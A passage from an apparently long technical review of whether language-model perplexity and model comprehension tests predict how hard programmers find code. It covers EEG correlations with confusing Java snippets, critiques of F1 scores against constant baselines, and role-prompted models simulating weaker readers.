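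This is the strongest argument for using a weak model to estimate human difficulty. Harder questions might make a strong model's test scores informative again, but greater ability can make a model's surprisal less like a person's. A large model trained on thousands of uses of a library may easily predict a call that a human reviewer has to look up, such as the one in Scalabrino and colleagues' browser-cookie example. It may also connect a name to a definition hundreds of lines earlier that the reviewer has forgotten.

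The argument does not favour the weakest model, because the simplest n-gram model was the worst of Goodkind and Bicknell's seven at predicting reading times. It also does not favour every model that is weaker than the best. StarCoder2-15B failed most of its comprehension tests, but it has over a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2, which matched human reading times better than the larger GPT-2 models did. If the results for prose also hold for code, a model can understand code badly and still predict it far too well to match human reading times.

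### The missing test on code

There seems to be no direct test of this argument on code, though several studies come close. A direct test would compute surprisal on the same code using models that differ only in size or amount of training, then compare how well each model's surprisal predicts human reading or answer times.

The earliest study suggests that stronger models match programmers better, but it measured preference rather than understanding. *Do Programmers Prefer Predictable Expressions in Code?* (Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) asked people to choose between equivalent lines of Java, and they chose the line that was more predictable under an n-gram model 62 percent of the time. In a second survey, with different pairs and a transformer, agreement rose to 67 percent, even though the first survey had used the pairs with the most extreme differences in surprisal. This result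 resembles Goodkind and Bicknell's and, like theirs, is weak evidence about large models because the models tested were small by current standards.

Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026) compared several newer models in *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* The perplexity of whole snippets matched human comprehension well for some models, but for others the correlation was weak or even negative. The choice of model evidently matters, but models can differ in training data and in how they split code into tokens, not only in size. The two datasets with comprehension scores also had only 50 and 20 snippets, so some of the variation may be noise.

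*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, which compares perplexity with EEG responses, reports very similar results for models of 1.3 to 9 billion parameters. Model size may matter less for code than for prose. Alternatively, all of these models may already be larger than the size that best predicts human responses, since for prose the best size was much smaller than any of them. The researchers did not test whether predictions get worse beyond a certain size.

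Two other studies compare small and large models but don't measure surprisal. Su and McMillan trained a model with about 350 million parameters on recordings of programmers' eye movements, and it predicted the order in which people look at code better than GPT-5 and Claude did. Its advantage may come from that training data rather than its size. Le and colleagues found that larger reasoning models were more accurate on obfuscated code, and that the models' pattern of errors across Python and JavaScript differed from that of students. They averaged over all the models when comparing them with students, so the study can't show whether the smaller models made more human-like errors.

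Casalnuovo and colleagues published the data from their 64 pairs, so a first test would not need new participants. Researchers could compute surprisal for the same lines with a family of models of increasing size and see which model best predicts the differences in answer time. The pairs would favour small models somewhat, because the original researchers chose them for their large differences in a very small model's surprisal. With only 64 pairs and an average effect of 7 percent, the comparison also might not distinguish between models of similar size. A more convincing test would choose the pairs without using any model and include the rare library calls and names on which small and large models should disagree most.

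## Perplexity and brain responses to confusing code

Dodd and colleagues found no sign that people look longer at tokens to which a model assigns low probability, but their two programs contained few such tokens. In *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025), Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues ran a more promising test, comparing a model's perplexity with readers' brain responses on code that people are known to misread. They published the paper at a 2026 software engineering conference as *Are Humans and LLMs Confused by the Same Code?*, and conclude in its abstract that models and people are "similarly confused".

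The brain data came from Bergum and colleagues, who used 72 pairs of confusing and clean Java snippets and found that atoms of confusion raised the voltage at the front of the head. Abdelsalam and colleagues asked whether this response is larger for the atoms that a model predicts less well.

### From tokens to a correlation

The researchers used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which ranked first among open models on a public leaderboard for writing Java when they chose it. For a single token, perplexity is one divided by the probability the model gave that token.

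An atom, or the matching part of the clean version, usually covers two or three tokens. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/64 and 1/2. Their perplexities are 2, 64 and 2, so the region's average perplexity is the geometric mean, about 6.3, and its maximum is 64. The researchers compared brain responses with the maximum because averaging hides a single surprising token. Ranking regions by maximum surprisal would give the same order.

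To measure the brain response, the researchers found the moment when a reader's eyes first rested on the region or closest to it. They took the average voltage between 400 and 800 milliseconds after that moment at one electrode, Fz, on the midline near the front of the head, and subtracted the average voltage in the 300 milliseconds before it. They then averaged the results over everyone who had read that version of the snippet, which was at most 12 people, and about ten on average after they removed the poor recordings.

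Each snippet then had one perplexity and one voltage. The researchers calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two separately for the 72 confusing snippets and the 72 clean ones. Pooling the snippets could have produced a correlation just because atoms raise both numbers. The separate correlation for the confusing snippets tests whether atoms with higher perplexity also produce larger responses.

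They picked the electrode and time window because those showed the clearest difference between confusing and clean code in the same recordings. This choice would bias a new comparison between the two versions, but it shouldn't create a correlation among the confusing snippets.

### Confusing versions surprise the model more

In one pair, the clean version moves a decrement (an expression such as `V1--`) into its own statement. The highest perplexity of any token in the marked region is 1 in the clean version and 555 in the confusing one, so the model gave one token of the atom a probability of about 0.2 percent. But the highest perplexity in the whole snippet is 2,661 in both versions, so that token lies outside the atom.

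All four measures were significantly higher in the confusing versions:

| Perplexity measure | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole snippet | 0.25 | 0.036 |
| Maximum in the whole snippet | 0.39 | 0.046 |
| Average over the marked region | 0.42 | below 0.001 |
| Maximum in the marked region | 0.45 | below 0.001 |

These effect sizes come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the pairs by the size of their difference and adds up the ranks in each direction. For the regional maximum, pairs in which the confusing version was more surprising made up about three quarters of the rank total, compared with the half expected by chance, so the confusing version must have been less surprising in at least ten of the 72 pairs.

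The result for the whole-snippet maximum is weaker than it looks because the test ignores ties, and the published figures fit only if 26 of the 72 pairs differed. In the other 46, the most surprising token was equally surprising in both versions, probably because it came before the atom, where the model had seen the same text in both. So even in snippets of a few lines, the most surprising token usually doesn't show where the atom is.

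### Larger responses to more surprising atoms

Among the confusing snippets, maximum perplexity had a correlation of 0.47 with the brain response (p < 0.001). With 72 snippets, the 95 percent interval for that correlation runs from about 0.26 to 0.64. A correlation of 0.47 means that perplexity and the brain response rank roughly two thirds of pairs of snippets in the same order. Among the clean snippets, the correlation was 0.05, which is not significant.

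The lack of a correlation in clean code may be due to the model predicting most clean regions easily. Their perplexities would then be close to 1, and their ranking would depend on tiny differences.

The main weakness of the 0.47 correlation is that the 72 snippets repeat about a dozen patterns. If numbers in unusual notation happen to have both high perplexity and large brain responses, while missing braces have neither, the correlation could be strong even if perplexity doesn't predict which of two post-increments is harder. Abdelsalam and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the patterns could affect the result. About six snippets per pattern are too few to show whether the correlation holds within each one.

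The small number of recordings per snippet is less of a problem for this result, since random noise usually weakens a correlation.

It is also unclear how well the brain response measures understanding. If Bergum and colleagues are right that it appears only when a reader resolves the uncertainty, an atom that people confidently misread could produce a weak response, and a proxy that matched the response would give that atom a low difficulty score. Their dataset contains the readers' answers and times for every snippet, but Abdelsalam and colleagues don't report how well perplexity predicts either. Comparing perplexity with those measures would test more directly whether it predicts misunderstanding.

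Research on prose suggests that perplexity and the brain response may also have different triggers. Surprisal is best known for predicting the N400, the earlier negative response, though *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400* also linked it to later activity at the front of the head. The causes of the frontal response are less settled. *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability* describes an early experiment in which it appeared only when readers had been led to expect a particular other word, and not when a word was merely hard to predict. Bergum and colleagues cite later studies that found it without a strong expectation.

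Perplexity doesn't distinguish code that is merely hard to predict from code that contradicts what a reader expected. The first variable name in a snippet has high perplexity because the programmer could have chosen many names, but a reader has no reason to expect a different one. In `3 + V1++`, a reader may have expected the expression to end after `V1`.

### Finding confusing regions from perplexity peaks

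Up to this point, the researchers had specified where the confusing code was. A useful tool would have to find it automatically, so they next searched each snippet for peaks in perplexity. A program kept the peaks that stood out enough from the surrounding tokens, extended each one to a meaningful unit, such as `V1--` instead of `--`, and merged neighbouring units into one region. The researchers chose the threshold for keeping a peak by testing it on these same snippets, so the method may do worse on new code.

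They then removed every region that a parser classed as an identifier, a type, control flow or punctuation. Identifiers and types often came early in the snippet, where the model has little context, so high perplexity there doesn't necessarily mean confusion. Control-flow regions tended to cover whole blocks, which made it hard to locate the source of the high perplexity. People rarely look directly at punctuation such as semicolons.

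These reasons are sensible, but they mean the method depends on people knowing in advance which peaks to ignore. The filter may also have removed some real atoms, since missing braces and misleading indentation both affect how people read control flow. Ignoring names did little harm in these snippets, whose variables have names such as `V1` and `R`. In ordinary code, the same filter would discard names like `twice`, which led many readers to the wrong answer in Hansen and colleagues' experiment.

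After filtering, 227 regions remained:

| | Confusing snippets | Clean snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Marked regions flagged | 46 of 72 | 27 of 72 |
| Marked regions not flagged | 26 | 45 |
| Other regions flagged | 69 | 85 |
| All flagged regions | 115 | 112 |

One passage of the paper swaps the 69 and the 85, but its totals and its discussion agree with the table.

The method flagged 64 percent of the atoms, but it also flagged 38 percent of the clean equivalents. As a test of whether a marked region contains an atom, it has an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.5 for chance. Its F1 is also 0.63, below the 0.67 from always answering "confusing". The number of flags doesn't distinguish confusing snippets from clean ones, since both had about 1.6 each.

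Of the 227 flags, 46 (one in five) marked an atom. The share would probably be lower in ordinary code, because atoms are much rarer there than in these snippets, half of which contained one by design. The experiment started with code that confuses people and tested whether it surprises a model, but someone using the tool needs to know whether code that surprises the model will confuse people.

Abdelsalam and colleagues argue that some of these apparent false alarms may point to real confusion. The clean versions are only meant to be less confusing than the atoms, and they may still confuse readers somewhat. For example, `12 & 3` compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 0, because their binary forms have no 1 in the same place. The clean version, `0b1100 & 0b0011`, writes the numbers in binary, which makes this visible, but a reader still has to know what `&` does. Unusual notation may also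 surprise the model even where it helps the reader, as unnecessary parentheses seemed to do in Casalnuovo and colleagues' experiment.

### Do the new regions confuse people?

To test whether the regions the method flagged matter to people, the researchers correlated perplexity with the brain response again, this time using those regions. They calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling whole snippets, because regions from the same snippet are not independent.

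| Flagged regions | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All in confusing snippets | 0.37 | 0.19 to 0.53 |
| Overlapping an atom | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.52 |
| New, in confusing snippets | 0.36 | −0.05 to 0.71 |
| All in clean snippets | 0.31 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Overlapping a clean equivalent | 0.38 | 0.10 to 0.70 |
| New, in clean snippets | 0.24 | −0.05 to 0.49 |

Both intervals for new regions include zero, but the estimates are positive and similar to the others, so the data don't show that the new regions are irrelevant. The table's two rows for confusing snippets may also be swapped. In the paper's text, the correlation is stronger for overlapping regions in both kinds of snippet, which doesn't match the table, and the larger group unexpectedly has the wider interval. If the rows are swapped, the correlation for new regions in confusing snippets is significant.

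In clean snippets, the correlation rose from 0.05 for the marked regions to 0.31 for the flagged ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the method detects subtle confusion that the original labels missed. That is possible, but they also chose the threshold and the filter, and other reasonable choices might have given a different result. Testing the same settings on new snippets would help settle this.

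Saarland University's press release *Humans and large language models respond surprisingly similarly to confusing program code* (2025) claims more than the data support. It credits the method with discovering more than 150 new patterns that coincided with increased brain activity. The 69 and 85 new regions add up to 154, but they are places in particular snippets, and nobody has shown that they form patterns that recur elsewhere. A correlation among flagged regions also doesn't show that brain activity was higher there than in the rest of the code. To show that, the researchers would have to compare flagged regions with similar ones that were easy for the model to predict, and they report no such comparison.

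### From a marked expression to a whole method

Abdelsalam and colleagues expected the whole-snippet measures to become less useful as code gets longer. Rong and colleagues tested such measures on longer code with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On Scalabrino and colleagues' 50 Java methods, the share of wrong answers people gave had a correlation of 0.18 with the perplexity of the whole method and 0.23 with the highest peaks in perplexity. On 20 output-prediction problems, the correlations with difficulty were 0.26 and 0.33. None of the four correlations was statistically significant.

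They also compared 171 pairs of methods from before and after a change that a reviewer had requested to make the code easier to understand. If perplexity tracked difficulty, the earlier version should usually have higher perplexity, but it did in only 47 percent of pairs, or 44 percent when they compared peak values. The test is useful because it compares two versions of the same method, although it relies on reviewers' opinions of what is easier to understand.

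The location of the peaks is part of the problem. Rong and colleagues found extreme values on conditions and loops, but also on type names, literals and separators. Every model they examined had larger peaks near the start of a method. A few tokens with extreme values can dominate the score for the whole method, and a longer method is more likely to contain one.

The human data are also noisy. On 25 of the 50 methods, between 40 and 60 percent of answers were correct, so there was no clear majority. Even on the other 25, the correlations across nine models ranged from 0.12 to 0.38 and none was significant, although Rong and colleagues describe some models as strongly aligned with people. On the 12 output-prediction problems with a clear majority, 17 of the 18 correlations were negative.

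The EEG comparison avoids most of these difficulties because the experimenters had already marked the two or three tokens that mattered. It is reasonable evidence that perplexity is informative about code already known to be confusing, but it gives little support for using perplexity to score a whole function.

### Surprise without error

A model may give `V1++` a low probability in some context and still work out its value correctly, so calling the model "confused" may wrongly suggest that it misunderstands the code.

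van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor (2026), in *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?*, tested whether atoms cause models to make mistakes. They took C++ code from three widely used libraries and asked ChatGPT (running GPT-5.3), GitHub Copilot (running Claude Haiku 4.5) and Gemini Flash 3.5 to predict its output, with five samples for each pattern. Increments and operator precedence, which mislead many people, caused no visible loss of accuracy in any model.

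Numbers in unusual notation did cause mistakes. ChatGPT got all five samples right without the unusual notation but only two with it, and Copilot dropped from five to four. The models read base-eight numbers as ordinary decimals, as people do when they mistake `013` for 13.

Five samples per pattern is very few, and nobody measured the perplexity of these models on the same code. Still, the results suggest that the atoms that cause a model's errors can differ from those that raise its perplexity. For post-increment, perplexity may predict human difficulty better than errors do, since the pattern caused these models no extra mistakes.

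### Small models as stand-ins for readers

Abdelsalam and colleagues got very similar results from five smaller models, the smallest with 1.3 billion parameters. A weak model therefore seems to be enough for this purpose, so checking every change to a codebase would take little compute.

The similarity doesn't show that weak models are better at processing code, or that model size never matters. In prose, large models diverge from people mainly on rare words, but these short calculations contain few rare names or library calls. Rong and colleagues tested models of different sizes on 25 real Java methods. With one way of summarising perplexity, the correlation with human difficulty was 0.32 for the smallest model and 0.15 for a 32-billion-parameter model, but with so few methods the difference could easily be due to chance.

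Abdelsalam and colleagues think that language models can stand in for programmers when researchers design experiments, helping them develop and check hypotheses. They also suggest tools that highlight or rewrite code with high perplexity. They argue that perplexity suits these uses because it can be computed for any code, needs no labels or equipment, and rises in the same places as a brain response that researchers associate with confusion.

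There is a good case for using perplexity to choose which snippets to test on people. A researcher with 500 candidate expressions could use it to pick 50 that are more likely to cause trouble, and the experiment would then show which of those don't confuse people. The case for using perplexity as a substitute for human participants is much weaker. A substitute has to be right about code that nobody has tested yet, and the results for the new regions, the closest thing to such a test, were inconclusive. The researchers warn that the link may be specific to atoms of confusion, and that other code, tasks and readers need testing.

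Bergum and colleagues recruited their 24 participants at one university, and 22 of them had between one and ten years of programming experience, so the results may not apply to beginners or senior engineers. Perplexity also doesn't account for differences between readers. Abdelsalam and colleagues suggest that future work could give the model information about the reader's experience, or about which parts of the code the reader has already seen.

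## Giving models the comprehension test that people took

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts code, but it doesn't show whether the model can work out what the code does. Giving models the same test as people is more direct. Scalabrino and colleagues had 63 people read and answer questions about 50 Java methods. In a separate study from the one on perplexity, Rong and colleagues gave nine models that test.

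Since the researchers treat understandability as a relation between a reader and a piece of code, they count a model as another kind of reader. A method can then be understandable to a professional but not to a student or GPT-4o, and researchers have to measure whether two readers agree instead of assuming it. The researchers say they are comparing behaviour, not predicting human judgments. But they also suggest that models could stand in for experts in large experiments, where professionals are hard to recruit. That would only work if a model's results predicted what professionals understand.

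### Four ways to score a model reader

Rong and colleagues used four proxies, P0 to P3, to decide whether a model had "understood" a method.

P0 uses the three questions that people answered, each with four options. The model answers each question 50 times, and its most common answer counts:

P0 = questions with a correct majority answer / questions asked

The pass mark is one half, as it was for people, so a model needs two correct answers out of three.

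The other proxies use summaries of what the method is for. The model writes 50 for each method, half for setting a cut-off and half for testing. P1 is the self-consistency score SSC, the average similarity over all pairs of summaries. The similarity measure, BERTScore, compares the words of two texts using vectors from a language model. A method passes if

1 − SSC ≤ τ

where τ is the 90th percentile of 1 − SSC across all the methods, calculated from the first half of the summaries.

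Summaries can agree and still be wrong, so the last two proxies bring in a stronger model: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. P2 compares each summary sᵢ with a reference summary r that one of these experts wrote:

P2 = (1/k) × the sum of M(sᵢ, r) over all k summaries

where M is again BERTScore. The main results use a cut-off of 0.45. If three summaries have similarities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 to the reference, the score is 0.5 and the method passes. For P3, an expert model reads the code and judges whether each summary is correct:

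P3 = summaries judged correct / k

with a pass mark of one half.

Only P0 resembles the test that people took, but people answered from memory, whereas a model given the method and the question together can refer to the code while answering. People, unlike the models, could also give up on a method, and they then scored zero even though they might have answered some of the questions correctly.

### Scores that a constant answer would match

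The table gives the F1 of each model and proxy against the human labels. The last row is for a predictor that always answers "understood".

| Model | P0 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-15B | 0.176 | 0.684 | 0.259 | 0 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 0.220 | 0.657 | 0.419 | 0 |
| WizardCoder-15B | 0.553 | 0.717 | 0.726 | 0.304 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.667 | 0.686 | 0.726 | 0.686 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.719 | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.709 |
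| Phi-4 | 0.722 | 0.711 | 0.726 | 0.709 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.727 | 0.718 | 0.722 | 0.726 |
| GPT-4 | 0.653 | 0.711 | 0.727 | 0.726 |
| GPT-4o | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.726 | 0.709 |
| Always "understood" | 0.726 | 0.726 | 0.726 | 0.726 |

Rong and colleagues conclude from these scores that models and people are in general partially aligned, and moderately so for P2 and P3. But none of the 36 scores is more than 0.001 above the constant answer's score.

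The published percentages are consistent with 151 cases, each pairing one method with one group of readers, such as undergraduates. People understood the method in 86 cases (57 percent), so always predicting that they would understand it gives an F1 of 0.726. Under P2, five of the nine models have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.57, which means they passed every method. For Qwen3-14B, Phi-4 and GPT-4o, the AUC is also exactly 0.5.

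According to the article's text, 82 percent of the labels are positive. That can't be right for these tables. A predictor that labels everything positive has a precision equal to the share of positive labels, so at 82 percent its F1 would be 0.90, far above every score in the table.

The published F1 of 0.667 for Qwen2.5-14B under P0 is also wrong, since the model's precision of 0.657 and recall of 0.535 give 0.590. That is well below the constant answer's F1, but this model's answers may be among the more informative ones because its precision is higher than the base rate.

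F1 has a known weakness, which is that a constant answer can score this well. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved this in general in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, and pointed out that F1 can change completely if the two labels swap roles. A code review tool would need to find the methods that people do not understand. With "not understood" as the positive label, GPT-4o's F1 under P2 falls from 0.726 to 0 because it never gives that label. StarCoder2-15B answers "not understood" every time under P3, so its F1 rises from 0 to 0.60.

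P1 almost guarantees high scores. About 90 percent of methods pass its cut-off whichever model wrote the summaries, because the cut-off depends only on how that model's methods compare with one another. The nine models' actual pass rates ranged from 78 to 99 percent. StarCoder2-15B passed 94 percent under P1 but none under P3, where an expert judged its summaries. Rong and colleagues suggest that wordy summaries confused the expert. The summaries may also have been wrong, since the model failed the questions on 45 of the 50 methods.

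### Comparisons with other predictors

Rong and colleagues report that P1 outperforms the classifiers that Scalabrino and colleagues trained on code metrics, and they give those classifiers' F1 as 0.60 to 0.66. That range matches Scalabrino and colleagues' results for predicting whether people claimed to understand a method. The range for predicting whether people actually understood it was 0.59 to 0.67.

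The two sets of scores also measure different things. Scalabrino and colleagues averaged the F1 for "understood" with the F1 for "not understood", and a constant answer would get only about 0.33 on that average. The nine models' P1 scores, calculated the same way, are between 0.36 and 0.50, so the older classifiers did better. The older classifiers also had higher AUCs, at 0.63 to 0.72 compared with 0.46 to 0.53 for the nine models.

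This removes the evidence that P1 is an improvement. It doesn't prove that code metrics beat language models, because the older classifiers learned from other people's answers about the same methods, while the language models received no human answers.

Rong and colleagues' evidence that the summary-based proxies are reliable has a similar problem. They show that these proxies agree with P0, the proxy closest to a real comprehension test. Under P2, the F1 for this agreement was 0.980 for Qwen3-14B and 0.976 for Phi-4 and GPT-4o. But Qwen3-14B passed 145 of the 151 cases under P0 and the other two models each passed 144, so labeling every case "understood" would give exactly the same F1 scores. A reliable proxy should also identify the few cases that a model failed under P0, but under P2 these models failed none.

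### Are models closer to professionals?

The most striking conclusion in the study is that models align most closely with professional developers, less with doctoral and master's students, and least with undergraduates. Rong and colleagues find this intuitive, since models have trained on a great deal of code that professionals wrote. The scores do rise in that order, but so do the base rates:

| Readers | Methods understood | Base rate | F1 of always "understood" | F1 of GPT-4o, lowest to highest proxy |
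|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 21 of 50 | 42% | 0.592 | 0.571 to 0.600 |
| Master's students | 17 of 35 | 49% | 0.654 | 0.627 to 0.667 |
| Doctoral students | 10 of 16 | 63% | 0.769 | 0.720 to 0.769 |
| Professionals | 38 of 50 | 76% | 0.864 | 0.851 to 0.874 |

The constant-answer scores for the four groups, 0.592, 0.654, 0.769 and 0.864, recur often in the published results. Under P2, seven of the nine models have exactly these scores in all four groups. Professionals understood more methods than students did, so a model that passes nearly everything agrees with professionals more often.

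When Rong and colleagues compare the models with professionals instead of with all readers, F1 averaged over the four proxies rises by 0.141 for GPT-3.5, 0.135 for GPT-4 and 0.143 for GPT-4o, but it also rises by 0.138 for a constant answer.

The highest score for professionals, 0.874, is only 0.01 above the constant answer's. A model gets this score by failing one of the 12 methods that professionals did not understand and passing the other 49 methods, including the other 11 that professionals did not understand.

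The human labels are fragile too. The 13 professionals read at most eight methods each, so each method had only about two professional readers on average. A different pair might well have given some methods the opposite label. The doctoral group had only three people.

### Does mixing readers hide a real signal?

Rong and colleagues noticed that many of their AUCs were close to 0.5. They explain that nearly everything happens to pass the cut-offs, and that pooling the groups hides any separation within a single group. If professionals understood a method and undergraduates didn't, the same model score has to match two opposite labels.

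Mixing the groups lowers the AUC, but not by much. If professionals understood every method that undergraduates understood, and a proxy ranked the 50 methods perfectly by difficulty, its AUC on the pooled labels would still be about 0.94. Mixing can bring a useful proxy close to 0.5 only if its scores are unrelated to what most of the groups understand. The researchers believe this is the case, since the AUCs for students stay near 0.5 at most cut-offs.

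For professionals, they varied the P2 cut-off and recorded each model's highest AUC, which ranged from 0.586 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to 0.706 for Qwen2.5-14B. Under P1, the highest AUC was 0.743, also for Qwen2.5-14B.

An AUC calculated from raw scores doesn't depend on a cut-off, which is why it stayed at 0.83 in the example with ten snippets. Each of the nine P1 values in the main results equals the average of the share of understood cases that passed and the share of other cases that failed. So the researchers must have calculated these values from the yes-or-no labels that the cut-off produced. This partly helps their case, because an AUC of 0.5 from such labels doesn't prove that the underlying scores contain no information.

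It also makes the peaks less impressive. With 38 understood methods and 12 others, the AUC of a worthless score typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.10. Choosing the best cut-off afterwards raises the AUC further. If the P2 curves also use yes-or-no labels, a worthless score would peak at about 0.59 or higher half the time. Four of the nine models peaked at 0.59 or lower. The best cut-offs also ranged from 0.42 to 0.70, so someone with new code would not know which one to use.

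Scores on the original questions offer a better test, because the pass mark was fixed in advance. The published scores for each group fit these numbers of methods passed under P0:

| Model | All 50 methods | 38 that professionals understood | 12 that they did not | 21 that undergraduates understood | 29 that they did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-15B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
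| Qwen2.5-14B | 23 | 21 | 2 | 10 | 13 |
| WizardCoder-15B | 24 | 19 | 5 | 9 | 15 |
| GPT-4 | 37 | 29 | 8 | 17 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45 | 36 | 9 | 21 | 24 |
| Qwen3-14B | 48 | 37 | 11 | 20 | 28 |
| Phi-4 | 48 | 37 | 11 | 20 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 49 | 38 | 11 | 21 | 28 |

Qwen2.5-14B passed 55 percent of the methods that professionals understood and 17 percent of those they didn't. For undergraduates, the difference was smaller, at 48 and 45 percent. For a single model, a gap as large as the one for professionals would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time, but this was the best result from nine models. All nine passed a larger share of the methods that professionals understood, though for most of them the difference was only one or two methods. The nine results are far from independent because they all depend on the same 12 difficult methods.

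So there could be a real but weak link with professionals' understanding. Less noisy labels might explain it. Scalabrino and colleagues found that professionals who read the same method varied less in their scores than undergraduates did, with average variances of 0.07 and 0.11. However, master's students varied even less, at 0.06, and their AUCs also stayed near 0.5. Testing a new set of methods, with more than two professionals reading each one, would be much better than analyzing these 50 further.

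### Models that fail or pass almost everything

A pass-or-fail score cannot rank two methods if the model passed both or failed both, so a model that passes almost all or almost none of the methods separates few pairs. Fifty methods make 1,225 pairs. StarCoder2-15B passed five methods, so its scores separate 5 × 45 of those pairs, or 18 percent. GPT-4o passed 49, so its scores separate only 4 percent. Qwen2.5-14B passed 23, so its scores separate 51 percent, close to the maximum for a pass-or-fail score.

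When a model passes only a few methods, those passes may be luck. Guessing among four options gets at least two of three questions right about 16 percent of the time, or on about eight methods out of 50. StarCoder2-15B and CodeLlama-13B each passed five. There is no sign that they understood any of the methods, so their results can't show which ones were easier for them to understand.

When a model scores at the ceiling, the questions are too easy for it. A model trained on a lot of documentation might also answer some of them from background knowledge, as people can, without using the method's code. Asking the questions without the code would show how often this happens, but Rong and colleagues don't report doing this.

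The ceiling also explains why GPT-3.5 had a higher F1 than GPT-4 under P0. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's tendency to choose certain answer positions held it back. Whatever the cause, GPT-4 failed 13 methods and GPT-3.5 failed five. When the constant answer does so well, a model can improve its F1 just by failing fewer methods, whether or not it fails the right ones.

All nine models are well behind the best models of late 2026. A current model would probably answer nearly all of these questions correctly, so replacing GPT-4o with a newer model would make P0 even less useful for ranking. A mid-range model passes some methods and fails others, which leaves more room for differences, but those differences don't necessarily match what people find hard. WizardCoder-15B passed 24 methods, one more than Qwen2.5-14B, but its passes were much less closely related to what professionals understood.

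### Telling a strong model to act like a weak reader

Rong and colleagues conclude that giving models a role did not reliably improve their alignment with people. They added a role to each prompt, such as "You are a bachelor's student" or a senior software engineer, and compared the results with those of the matching group of people. If strong models pass everything, a role might have helped by making them read like someone less skilled.

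The role changed almost nothing for the models near the ceiling. Qwen3-14B's P0 scores were the same in all four groups with and without it. The role did affect GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 agreed less with professionals when prompted as a senior engineer, with its F1 under P0 falling from 0.867 to 0.719, and more with undergraduates when prompted as a Bachelor's student, with its F1 rising from 0.636 to 0.697. The score of 0.697 is about 0.10 above that of the constant answer for that group, the largest margin in the study. One good result among 144 combinations of model, proxy and group could easily be luck, but it is a reason not to rule out role prompts for every model.

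Research on school tests shows that strong models have difficulty acting less capable. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used about 72,000 answers that 2,359 Norwegian pupils gave to reading questions. They asked six models to answer as a typical pupil aged 10 or 11, and told them that such a pupil may make mistakes. The pupils got 69 percent right, while the models got between 96 and 99 percent. Random guessing got 38 percent right, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's. Within the GPT and Gemini families, the more capable model was further from the pupils.

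Balog and Bakken had more success when they limited what the model could use. Their system first extracts a small number of facts from the text, then answers from those facts alone, to imitate a child's limited working memory. This narrowed the gap for several models. The approach might suit code, but it would need testing against people, because a model could fail as often as they do but on different snippets.

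Simulated students have worked better in mathematics. *Take Out Your Calculators*, a 2026 study of school maths questions, used open models to simulate students and predicted the questions' real difficulty with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82, depending on the grade. It also found that most models that were weaker at maths simulated students better than stronger models did. That supports using weak models as simulated readers, at least in a subject where they can solve some of the problems. The simulated students' results tracked difficulty even though their most common wrong answer matched that of real students on only 31 to 47 percent of questions.

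### Scores with more than two values

Another way to avoid floor and ceiling effects is to use a finer score than pass or fail. Researchers can use the probability that a model gives the correct option, which may be 0.99 on one question and 0.60 on another even if the model answers both correctly. They can also test many models and score each question by the share that answer it correctly.

Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, had models compare the difficulty of pairs of questions from two medical licensing exams and also answer the questions. Thirteen open models answered each question, and the researchers recorded whether they were right, the probability of the correct option, how evenly the probabilities were spread, and the gap between the top two options. The best predictions had correlations of 0.447 and 0.494 with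 how hard the questions were for people. Most of that accuracy came from the comparisons. Adding the signals from the models' answers brought only small gains, which could be due to chance.

Testing many models has a further problem if they all find the same things easy. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, treated more than 20 models as a class of students and estimated the difficulty of each question with the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

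P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is the ability of the model answering and β is the difficulty of the question. The difficulty estimates matched those of real students even less well than the models' direct ratings did, because many questions that people found hard were trivial for the models. Asking the models to answer as weak students changed their results little.

Results on code have been more encouraging when models attempt each program many times. Le and colleagues tested seven small models on the 20 programs that 50 undergraduates had worked through. Each program had an original version and four obfuscated ones. The models predicted the output 25 times per version, under 21 different prompts, so each version got a share of correct answers instead of a single pass or fail. For the four models trained to reason before answering, these shares correlated with the students' accuracy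 at 0.30 to 0.47. For the other three, the correlations were at most 0.10.

The highest correlation came from Phi-4 Mini, which got only 3 to 6 percent of its answers right. Le and colleagues describe this model as at the floor, but its few correct answers tended to be on the versions that students also found easier. Running a model several times on each snippet can therefore recover some information that a single pass or fail loses. Part of the agreement may come from the programming language, because both the students and this model did better on Python than on JavaScript. The student results are also noisy, with about six answers per version.

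When Le and colleagues divided the students into beginners, intermediates and experts, the reasoning models' average correlations were between 0.24 and 0.30, with no reliable difference between the groups. This doesn't support the idea that models most resemble experienced readers, although the experts were still undergraduates, so it isn't a direct test against professionals. Unlike F1, correlation doesn't automatically rise when a group gets more answers right, and by this measure the apparent advantage for more skilled readers was absent.

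## Asking models to rate or rank code

Researchers can ask a model to rate how readable a function is, or to say which of two functions is easier to understand. Comprehension questions need an answer key for every new snippet, and a capable model gets nearly all of them right. Ratings and comparisons avoid both problems.

A model that matches people's ratings of code may still not predict how well they understand it. Human-rated code is also scarce. *Back to the Future* (2026) combines five public collections with one of its own, for a total of only 1,100 snippets.

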